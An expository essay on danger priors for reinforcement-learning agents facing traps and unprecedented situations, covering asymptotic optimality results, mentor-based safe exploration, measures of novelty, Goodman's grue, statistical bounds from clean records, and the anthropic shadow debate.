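# Danger priors for capable agents in situations without human precedent

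## Why an agent needs to know about danger before it acts

In the theory of learning and decision-making, an agent is anything that chooses an action, sees what follows and chooses again, such as a robot, a trading program or a person. Agents learn a great deal by trial and error, but some errors leave them unable to try again. An agent that can make such errors needs some idea of what is dangerous before it starts. That idea is its danger prior, the part of its starting beliefs about which actions or situations may be disastrous.

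People mostly inherit their beliefs about danger. Nobody needs to touch a power line to learn to stay away from one, because people who learned the danger have passed on the warning. An agent still needs such beliefs when its actions lead to situations no person has faced, but nobody has the experience to base them on. Examples include a new kind of experiment, engineering on a scale nobody has attempted, and a technology with no forerunner.

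Most of the exact results on this problem come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from reward.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

An agent's environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things are going. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after any history of actions, observations and rewards.

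*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Marcus Hutter used the same example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), with a reward of 1 at every step in heaven and 0 at every step in hell. Hell is a trap, meaning a situation that permanently rules out good outcomes.

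The agent must press one of two buttons. In one possible world the left button leads to heaven, and in the other the right button does. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible worlds before it has evidence of its own, which here are one half each. After pressing a button, it multiplies each world's prior probability by the probability of what it has just seen in that world, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These updated probabilities are its posterior. In this problem a single observation makes the agent certain which world it is in, but by then it is too late to choose the other button.

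The true world is one of the two the agent considers, an assumption known as realizability. Real agents often lack this advantage, but it doesn't help the agent here.

Cleverness does not help either, because better planning and better statistics get more out of evidence, and before the first press there is none. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), expresses this in terms of regret, the total reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. Over m steps, the policy "press left" has regret 0 in one world and m in the other, and "press right" has the reverse. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of m/2 in both. In this theory, an agent counts as learning only if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average loss per step shrinks to zero. No policy achieves that in both worlds.

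A label on one of the buttons, a message from someone who has pressed one, or a theory of how the machine behind them works would help. Each would give the agent information that it did not get by acting. Real choices are rarely so symmetrical, but when a person finds one of two real buttons more alarming, the alarm comes from things that person already knew.

### Assuming that the agent can always recover

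Learning theory mostly assumes this problem away. The standard model is the Markov decision process, a set of states in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Theorists then assume ergodicity, meaning that from any state, some policy will take the agent to any other. (Definitions vary. Leike's thesis uses "ergodic" only when every policy gets there eventually, and calls the looser condition "weakly communicating".) Another version lets the agent start over at intervals, as in a video game. Either way, the agent can try everything because it can make up for any loss later.

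Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, remark that "there is no such thing as real danger" in an environment where an agent can always recover. This is true by definition. They also point out that assuming recovery is always possible can fail badly. An algorithm that assumes bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has some other shape, but an algorithm that assumes it can recover from everything may fail catastrophically in a world with traps it can't escape, because its designers didn't account for catastrophe.

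A less obvious way to make the same move is to change how the agent is graded. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter suggests counting the wrong press as one wrong decision instead of as m lost rewards. He thinks this is fairer, since the agent had too little information to decide correctly. Tor Lattimore and Hutter turned the idea into a formal standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent meets the standard if, in the long run, it does as well as anyone could from wherever it has ended up. An agent in hell therefore meets it, because nothing it does there makes any difference and so everything it does is optimal. For this reason *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, advises taking the standard "with a grain of salt". Plaut and colleagues object more simply that a robotic car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

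Current theory still needs some such assumption. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) constructs a case in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time, then restores learnability by assuming weak communication. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) goes further and allows irrevocable decisions, such as descending a slope too steep to climb again. Its algorithms find the best long-run policy, but they start with the transition graph, a map of which states each action can lead to, which already shows which moves can't be undone. Yu and Heidt note that an agent could in principle learn this map by exploring. That is reasonable in their setting, where data may come from a simulator or several separate runs, but an agent with a single run would enter a region before learning that it has no exit.

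### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

Cohen and colleagues showed that without the assumption of recovery, even the lenient standard, which does not count early mistakes against the agent, is too demanding.

The class of environments consists of all those whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including some with traps and some whose rules change over time. A policy's value is the agent's expected total future reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best value available from its present position shrinks to zero with probability 1.

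They prove that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in a true environment that satisfies a condition they call "No Heaven", then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, and the event can be the agent's own destruction.

The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some situation keeps recurring, and that there is a plan the agent could carry out in it but has tried only finitely often, say seven times.
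2. Imagine a second world that matches the true one exactly until the eighth try, and in which the eighth try brings maximal reward forever. A computer could calculate this world's probabilities, so the guarantee has to hold there as well.
3. As long as the agent holds back from the eighth try, the two worlds look identical, so it behaves identically in both. In the second world it passes up a value of 1 each time the situation recurs. By the No Heaven condition its actual value does not approach 1, so the gap never closes, and the guarantee fails.
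4. The agent must therefore try again, and the same reasoning applies to the ninth try and to all later ones. It tries every such plan infinitely often.
5. If one of those plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With ε at one per cent, fewer than one agent in a hundred survives 500 tries.

The agent avoids destruction only if the destructive plans stop being available, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program can be unable to destroy itself without lacking anything, but a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction left has lost many other abilities too. Cohen and colleagues observe, for example, that psychiatric hospitals worry about patients having pens. A similar result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

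The "No Heaven" condition excludes true environments in which the agent's value approaches 1, meaning that it ends up with nearly maximal reward permanently. An agent in that state would have no reason to try anything else. The paper's example is a designer who decides to give the agent maximal reward forever and builds it to recognize that decision, which would effectively freeze its policy. The condition still allows maximal rewards that recur occasionally. It seems a mild assumption about the real world, and the conclusion holds without it for the asymptotically optimal agents already in the literature.

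In a small experiment, researchers put three of those agents in a ten-by-ten grid with hidden reward dispensers and traps. A trap gave a reward of −30 forever. As expected, the agents explored until they fell into a trap. The only agent that did better left its exploring to a guide who knew where the traps were.

It is unclear how much the theorem should worry us, because it concerns the infinite future, gives no date, and allows the tries to come further and further apart. The imagined worlds in step 2 are rather silly, but I think their silliness is the most instructive part of the proof. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough up would let him fly. He sensibly never tested it, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

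A guarantee that covers every computable world must cover the one where the eighth jump works. An agent can dismiss that world as far-fetched only by acting on a prior, and the guarantee no longer holds if it does.

An agent that acts on its prior can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the certain one. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent takes the certain action from then on. It may be missing the higher reward, and it will never find out. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable given the theorem, but it makes the agent's results depend on how good its prior was.

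### Safe priors and correct priors

A danger prior should be safe, meaning that an agent acting on it stays out of traps, and correct, meaning that it does not rule out harmless actions. Meeting both requirements is difficult, though either is trivial alone. A prior on which every action looks deadly rules out all the actions that lead to traps, and no harmless action is ruled out if nothing looks deadly.

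The probability of danger that an agent starts with can decide whether it ever tries an unfamiliar action. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while an untried one gives 0.6 at every step if it is harmless and leaves the agent with 0 forever if it is a trap. An agent that maximizes expected reward will try the new action only if it puts the probability of a trap below one sixth. An agent that starts at 10 per cent therefore tries it, and loses all future reward if it is a trap. An agent that starts at 20 per cent never tries it, and if the action is harmless, gives up a sixth of the reward it could have had at every step.

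Experience doesn't correct an agent that is too bold until it is already in a situation it can't escape. It never corrects one that is too timid, because that agent would have to take the action it avoids to learn that the action is safe.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed an extreme case of the timid error, which they call the dogmatic prior. It can be built around any computable policy, such as "do nothing". The prior includes an added world that behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect while it follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. This world gets nearly all the weight, for instance 99 per cent. While the agent follows the policy, the added world and the agent's ordinary expectations predict the same observations, so the posterior stays at 99 per cent however long it waits. The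 agent departs only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy. The prior gives some probability to every computable environment, so realizability holds if the true one is computable, yet the agent never learns that it could have departed without this penalty. Whether the agent is safe depends on whether doing nothing is safe, which the prior does not establish.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this side of the problem "Bayesian paranoia" and says a learning agent has to steer between it and falling into traps. Pessimistic agents deliberately lean towards paranoia, judging an action by how it turns out in the worse of the worlds they still consider plausible.

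### Where the knowledge could come from

Plaut and colleagues find two approaches in the literature that don't assume all errors are recoverable: giving the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, or letting it ask for help. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Both approaches also rely on someone who already knows something about where the traps are. The researchers in the grid experiment easily met this requirement because they wrote the program that placed the traps.

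Cohen and colleagues end with a more natural case, raising children. Parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not its neck. By the time the child goes out alone, its beliefs should be accurate enough for it to recognize which unknowns to avoid. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of "parenting" too.

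Parents can warn a child about stairs without working out the danger themselves, because other people have fallen and broken their necks. An agent running a reaction that no laboratory has run, or releasing something that has never existed outdoors, is like a child whose parents have never seen a staircase. It still needs a prior that is both safe and roughly correct before it acts. Who or what could supply that prior when no person has been in the situation?

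## What it means for a situation to have no precedent

A precedent is a past case that resembles the present one in the respects that matter. Every situation resembles past ones in some respects and differs in others, so whether it has a precedent depends on which resemblances matter. That depends partly on how the situation is new.

A situation can lack precedent because people combine familiar things for the first time, as when a patient takes two common drugs that nobody has taken together. A familiar quantity can also reach a new size, as in a dam twice as high as any before it. Or a device can work by a new mechanism that follows known physical laws. Einstein described the effect behind the laser in 1917, but nobody had to protect their eyes from a laser until Theodore Maiman built the first one in 1960. There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of. A glassmaker colouring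 glass with uranium in 1850 could not have listed radiation as a hazard, because radioactivity was unknown until 1896.

Existing knowledge helps less and less further down this list. A pharmacologist who knows how the body breaks down each drug can often predict a clash, and an engineer can calculate the load on a taller dam. But someone has to think of the laser before anyone can work out what it does to a retina, and the glassmaker didn't know there was anything to ask about.

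### Three measures and one reactor

Suppose an agent runs a chemical reactor and has made 10,000 batches at temperatures between 60 and 80 degrees. For some of those batches, a mentor (a trusted adviser who can choose an action for the agent) showed it what to do. The agent is now considering a batch at 81 degrees. How new is this situation?

Plaut and colleagues answer with a distance. They describe each state by a list of numbers, which makes it a point in space, and look for the nearest point where the mentor recommended the action that the agent now has in mind. If that point is too far away, the agent asks for help. Distance is informative only under an assumption they call local generalization. Write s for the present state, s′ for an earlier one, π(s) for the mentor's action in s, and μ(s, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in s. The assumption is that for some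 constant L,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

An agent that does in s what the mentor recommended in s′ can lose only a limited amount of safety compared with asking again, and the limit shrinks as the states get closer. If L is 0.001 per degree and the mentor's nearest recommendation was at 80 degrees, reusing it at 81 adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. At 120 degrees the limit is 4 points. The agent needs to know only the distance to the nearest known state, not L or the coordinates. This is still a demanding requirement, and Plaut and colleagues compare it to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which machine learning does not have.

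Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define precedent using whole histories, up to and including the agent's latest action, rather than distances. They point out that the same state hardly ever recurs in a complex world, and that an action that was safe in a state may no longer be safe there if the world's rules change. An event is a set of histories, and it happens at a given step if the history at that step belongs to the set. It is unprecedented if it has not happened at any earlier step. An event can concern an action's likely effects as well as the action itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give the example of an action that will probably result in an email to the White House.

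By this definition, "a batch above 80 degrees" is unprecedented and "a batch above 70 degrees" is not. The definition doesn't allow for degrees of novelty, so batches at 81 and 120 degrees are equally unprecedented. But an event can involve more than temperature. If temperature is the only coordinate, a batch at 70 degrees is at distance zero from many earlier ones, but it may be the first since corrosion thinned the vessel wall to five millimetres. No one needs to specify such an event in advance. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave its first occurrence to the mentor, provided that recognizing it from the history does not take too much computation.

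Asking whether something has happened before requires choosing an event, and there are endlessly many. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid choosing one by measuring the shortest description that singles out the present moment. Their measure, stopping complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at exactly this point. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, compare it to telling a driver which exit to take. "The Nth exit" takes about log₂ N bits, which grows with N, while "the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver can't recognize that exit when she reaches it.

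A low stopping complexity therefore means high novelty. If a history ends with the nth occurrence of an event E, its stopping complexity is at most

K(E) + K(n) + a constant,

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event and K(n) that of the shortest description of the number. For a first occurrence, n is 1 and costs almost nothing. "The first batch above 80 degrees" needs a comparison and a round number. An ordinary batch, say number 7,316 at 70 degrees, may have no better description than its place in the sequence, which takes about 13 bits on top of the instructions for counting. After ten billion batches it would take about 33, so the measure separates the novel from the routine more sharply as the history gets longer. It also has a quirk. Batch number 10,000 counts as rather novel, whatever its temperature, because 10,000 is easy to describe.

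Moments this distinctive are rare. Andreev and colleagues show that, however long a history is, fewer than 2ⁿ of its moments can have a complexity below n bits, so fewer than 1,024 can be below 10 bits. But an agent can't expect to gather so much experience that only complex events are still to come. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They see a practical counterpart in self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

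No program can calculate stopping complexity exactly. A search may find a shorter description, which would show that a moment is more novel than it seemed, but failing to find one does not show that the moment is familiar. This is a problem for a cautious agent, which needs to confirm that a moment is familiar before treating it that way.

### New under one description, familiar under another

The batch at 81 degrees has no precedent if it is described as the first above 80. It has many if it is described as a batch between 50 and 100 degrees, or as a small increase like those that took the agent from 60 to 80. The record of 10,000 batches is the same under every description, so it can't determine which one to use. For distances, the choice of coordinates and units determines the description. For events, the choice of event does, and for stopping complexity, the choice of programming language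 does.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" to show that the same observations can fit conflicting predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains the word using emeralds. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second predicts that the first emerald discovered after the date will be blue.

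The form of the definitions gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because we start with "green" and "blue" as our basic words. Goodman showed this by adding "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

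The reactor's 10,000 batches fit "the vessel holds" and "the vessel holds up to 80 degrees and bursts above that" equally well. Many real materials change behavior at a threshold, as water does when it boils at 100 degrees at ordinary pressure, even though the second hypothesis looks as contrived as grue. An agent that dismissed every hypothesis of this form would wrongly rule out boiling points. The imagined world in which the eighth try brings endless reward also has this form.

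Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a record of use. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, and when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should choose the one with the better entrenched words. This describes how people reason, but it is least reliable in situations without precedent, where a danger prior is needed. When the first laser was built in 1960, "half a watt of light" was a well entrenched description, and people had long experience of lamps that were harmless to look at while giving out that much light. The description grouped the laser with those lamps, although a laser beam of the same power can blind.

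When the evidence consists of frequencies, philosophers call the difficulty the reference class problem. The batch at 81 degrees belongs to three classes that might be used to estimate its chance of an accident. The first is this reactor's batches, which have had 0 accidents in 10,000. The second is first runs above a previous maximum at all plants, where we can suppose the accident rate is 1 in 200. The third is this reactor's batches at 81 degrees, which has no past cases. A narrower class usually resembles the case more closely but has fewer members, and for an unprecedented situation the narrowest class is empty. The agent has to use the accident rate of some wider class, and its danger prior depends on which one it picks.

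### Giving short descriptions more weight

One reply is that shorter descriptions should count for more. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes this precise by defining a thing's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A one-line program can print a thousand 9s, while a program that prints a thousand random digits has to contain the digits themselves. In the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed, each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its starting weight. If "bursts above 80 degrees" takes 20 more bits than "holds", the agent initially gives it about a millionth of the weight it gives "holds".

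Safe batches below 80 degrees do not lower that ratio, because both hypotheses predicted them. The ratio depends on the length of the shortest program that can specify the moment of change, which stopping complexity measures. The lower the stopping complexity, the more weight Ebtekar and Cohen's agent gives to grue-like worlds, in which everything goes as before until now and then goes wrong.

But the length of a description depends on the language, and anyone can design a programming language in which a long, complicated string has a one-letter name. The *Treatise* proposes using a single unbiased language for everything, and suggests the basic instruction set of an ordinary processor. In that language, a program that uses the one-letter name must also contain the whole string. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that the odd hypothesis becomes the simpler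 one when "grue" and "bleen" are the basic terms, and lists the puzzle among those that need more work.

A standard theorem limits the damage that a poor choice of description language can do. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so description lengths in the two differ by at most a constant. The constant stops mattering over a long stream of data. But an agent deciding whether to take one unprecedented action has no such data about the action's consequences, and a shift of 20 bits can turn odds of a million to one into even odds. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which can keep an agent doing nothing forever, comes from a poor choice of language.

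Engineers describe reactors by temperature, pressure and concentration because generations of chemists found that those quantities predict what happens. A preference for descriptions that are short in the engineers' language therefore builds in a good deal of human experience. This preference should work well within a regime, a range of conditions in which the same regularities hold, but there is less reason to trust it outside.

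### A small change that matters and a large one that does not

Plaut and colleagues consider two spots on an X-ray, one 3 millimetres across and the other 3.1. The two probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the small difference in size would be misleading. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but whatever supplies the encoding or the distances has to reflect the jump at 3 millimetres.

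In the reactor example, an agent without this knowledge would ask for help almost all the time. Suppose that just above 80 degrees the reaction starts to produce heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a degree, so L has to be about 1 per degree. To keep the added risk below 0.1 percentage points, the agent would have to treat any batch more than a thousandth of a degree from a known one as unfamiliar.

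The other two measures do better here, since 81 degrees is a new maximum and easy to describe. They do worse if the threshold lies inside the familiar range. Suppose the reaction runs away only above 74.3 degrees with more than 0.37 per cent of some impurity, and the agent has met each condition but never both together. The combination is unprecedented, but describing it may well take more bits than giving the batch's number, which can describe any batch. This batch's stopping complexity would then be no lower than that of a routine one.

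The opposite case is the space probe Voyager 1, which has been the most distant human-made object since 1998 and sets a new record for distance from the Sun every day. It is billions of kilometres from where engineers tested it and so, by that measure, far from any known state. Passing 20 billion kilometres from the Sun was unprecedented and can be described in a few words, but it did the probe no harm. An agent that stopped to ask at every such milestone would gain nothing.

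Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so it cannot take some harmless actions, including any that would achieve something beyond its mentors' abilities. To do better, an agent would need to know where one regime ends and another begins, which it cannot learn by counting kilometres or bits. Voyager's engineers could disregard the distance because physics gave them good reason to think that another million kilometres of nearly empty space would be much like the last. To judge the batch at 81 degrees, someone would have to know how heat production and cooling each change with temperature.

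## What a record without disaster can and cannot show

The agent running the reactor has no theory of heat and cooling, but it has a record of 10,000 batches without an accident. Statisticians have several standard ways to estimate the risk from such a record.

### Turning a clean record into a number

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the oldest of these in the eighteenth century. Suppose that every batch has the same unknown probability p of an accident, and that before the first batch the agent considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given p, the probability of n clean batches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each value of p by that probability and taking the average gives the chance of an accident in the next batch:

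∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

After 300 clean batches, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next one fails at 1/302, or about a third of one per cent. Laplace applied the rule to the sun, which he took to have risen every day for 5,000 years, and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are far better for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons, a remark his critics ignored when they mocked the calculation.

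The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on risk without a prior. If p is the risk per batch, the chance of n clean batches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a limit close to 3/n once n is above 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean batches, the agent can say with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent per batch.

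Drug regulators rely on this rule for side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can overstate how frequent an unobserved side effect is. Reading "no events" as "no risk" is a more worrying error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long. In a six-week trial of 300 patients, the 1 per cent limit covers only harms that appear within those six weeks.

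With no batches, n is 0. The rule of succession then gives 1/2, and the rule of three gives no limit, because (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is. The 1/2 is just the average of the values the agent started with. If the agent had divided accidents into fires and leaks, and treated "fire", "leak" and "no accident" alike, the same reasoning would have given a 2/3 chance of an accident. The first clean batch lowers Laplace's figure only from 1/2 to 1/3, and rules out only risks above 95 per cent.

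Even a long record may be too short when the accident would be a disaster. To lower the limit to one in a million per batch, the agent would need three million clean batches, which would take more than 800 years at ten a day. Small risks also add up. On Laplace's assumptions, an agent that has completed 300 clean batches has only about an even chance of completing the next 300 without an accident.

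### Faults of a kind nobody has seen

These rules count occurrences of a single event, such as an accident. They do not estimate how likely the next fault is to be of a kind the agent has never met. Good–Turing estimation does this by dividing the number of kinds of fault seen exactly once by the total number of faults observed.

Suppose the reactor's log lists 50 faults: 20 sticking valves, 15 drifting sensors, 8 stalled pumps, 4 power dips, one blocked filter, one cracked gasket and one bird in the air intake. Three kinds of fault appear only once, so the estimated probability that the next fault is a new kind is 3/50, or 6 per cent.

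To see why, imagine hiding one of the 50 entries at random. The hidden entry is the only one of its kind if it is the filter, the gasket or the bird, and the probability of that is 3/50. If the next fault is like a random entry from the log, it should be of a new kind about as often.

The log provides this estimate without anyone having to imagine the new faults in advance. But the estimate covers only how often new faults will occur, not how serious they will be, so a bird in the intake counts the same as an explosion. It also depends on how finely the agent sorts its faults. If the agent records every fault in enough detail, all 50 are unique and the estimate rises to 100 per cent. If it has logged 300 batches as "normal", no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, although the rule of three still allows a risk of up to 1 per cent.

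### When the next case is unlike the others

All three methods assume that past and future cases are drawn alike, as if from one well-shaken urn. Statisticians call this exchangeability: shuffling the cases into a different order would not change the probability of the sequence. (The rule of three assumes something stricter, that every case is independent and carries the same risk.)

This may be close to the truth for the agent's ordinary batches. Batch 4,000 is much like batch 7,000, and a batch at 70 degrees tomorrow could have come anywhere in the log. But the agent chose 81 degrees because it had never used that temperature, so a batch at 81 degrees is not interchangeable with the earlier ones. The 10,000 clean batches put the risk below 0.03 per cent for another batch like them, but n is 0 for the batch at 81 degrees unless the agent has some other reason to think that both temperatures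 belong to the same regime.

A capable agent repeatedly creates this problem for itself, and the order in which it tries actions may make its record misleading. A sensible agent tries the actions that look safest first, so its record consists mostly of those, and the actions it has yet to try are on average more dangerous. The better the agent is at judging danger, the more biased its clean record is.

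One repair is to count regimes instead of batches. If the agent has entered 20 new regimes without a disaster, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the risk of the next entry. This bound is much weaker than the one the batches seemed to offer, and it still assumes that the twenty-first regime is like the first twenty, which is doubtful if the agent can enter it only because of its new abilities.

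*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) also applies this kind of reasoning to the human species, which has survived for at least 200,000 years. If extinction has a constant yearly rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the paper treats that rate as a nearly certain upper limit. A lower confidence requirement gives a limit of 1 in 87,000. These limits cover natural causes that nobody has discovered, which a list of known hazards would miss.

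But it applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it offers no such guarantee about nuclear weapons or climate change, which our ancestors did not face. They note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit.

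### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Some disasters could never appear in a record because they would have killed whoever was keeping it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate such risks.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a probability P of one half in a given period, and humans survive it with probability Q of one tenth. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 planets with observers, and those on only 50 of them, or 1 in 11, would find an eruption in their geological record. The true chance of an eruption, one half, is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Where Q is zero, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

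The paper reports a possible trace of the shadow in the Earth's impact craters, since the very largest are all old, but the trace is slight at best. In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a forum discussion of the paper, a reader replotted the craters and found only a faint sign of the pattern.

If the shadow is real, one remedy is to use evidence that the disaster would not have erased. For example, astronomers can estimate how often stars pass close to one another by counting nearby stars, whatever has happened to Earth. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) apply this idea to disasters that would destroy whole planets. They point out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and that people on Earth could have noticed if one had.

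The hardest case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore estimated its frequency from the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They combined Earth's date with estimates of when habitable planets form and concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the average wait before vacuum decay destroys a given region is at least 1.1 billion years.

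In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that this inference doesn't work for most disasters. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If planets face a constant risk only after they form, late planets are as likely to survive a given number of years as early ones, so the risk can't be inferred from Earth's formation date. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would also prevent planets from forming.

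### Whether survival counts as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no need to work around the anthropic shadow, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. The existence of people today is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare.

A larger count of planets makes the argument easier to follow. Take a million violent planets, where the chance of an eruption is one half per period, and a million calm ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both, people survive an eruption one time in ten. After 11 periods:

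| | Calm planets | Violent planets |
|---|---|---|
| Still have people | about 391,000 | about 1,390 |
| Have people and exactly one past eruption | about 38,600 | about 540 |

Among the planets that still have people, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common on violent planets (39 per cent) as on calm ones (10 per cent), which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But hardly any violent planets still have people, so someone who finds one eruption in 11 periods is about 72 times as likely to be on a calm planet as on a violent one. The observed frequency, 1 in 11, is therefore the right guide. The survival probability Q does not affect the ratio of 72, because it reduces both numbers in the bottom row by the same factor.

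The factor of 5.5 therefore correctly gives the frequency that survivors will typically find when the true chance is one half. But people who look at a geological record know the frequency and want to estimate the chance. Thomas describes the mistake of using the factor for this as neglecting the base rate.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who has studied Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have watched an eruption wipe out life on Earth, so her evidence has no survivorship bias. She and a person on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason why their estimates should differ. He makes a similar point about vacuum decay. Taking the 13.7 billion years without it at face value rules out an average wait of less than about 4.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence. This is a stronger result than the 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom got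 at the same confidence level with a longer argument.

Thomas acknowledges that part of his argument is controversial. Philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on the outcome. On some views, a person who learns who she is after starting out not knowing should shift her beliefs towards worlds with fewer people, which means ordinary reasoning about chance must be corrected. Thomas thinks it would be odd if estimating a coin's bias required a theory about how many people exist. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and concludes that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that a surprisingly small human action could set it off.

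The dispute makes little difference to estimates of human extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their upper limit on the extinction rate by supposing that humans needed a lucky step, such as the beginning of language, before anyone could study the past. Even when that step was extremely improbable, the limit less than doubled. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that completed the step would have done so early and would therefore have a short history. The limit fails only if the step was almost certain to take close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

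Deliberately choosing survivors can still mislead a developer about risk. Suppose she starts 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself at every step. After 300 steps about 49 are left, and their logs show no disasters. If she picks one of the 49 because it survived, its log tells her nothing about the risk, since some copies would probably have survived anyway. If she had picked a copy at random before the start and it survived, the rule of three would apply. She could also estimate the risk by counting how many of the 1,000 are gone.

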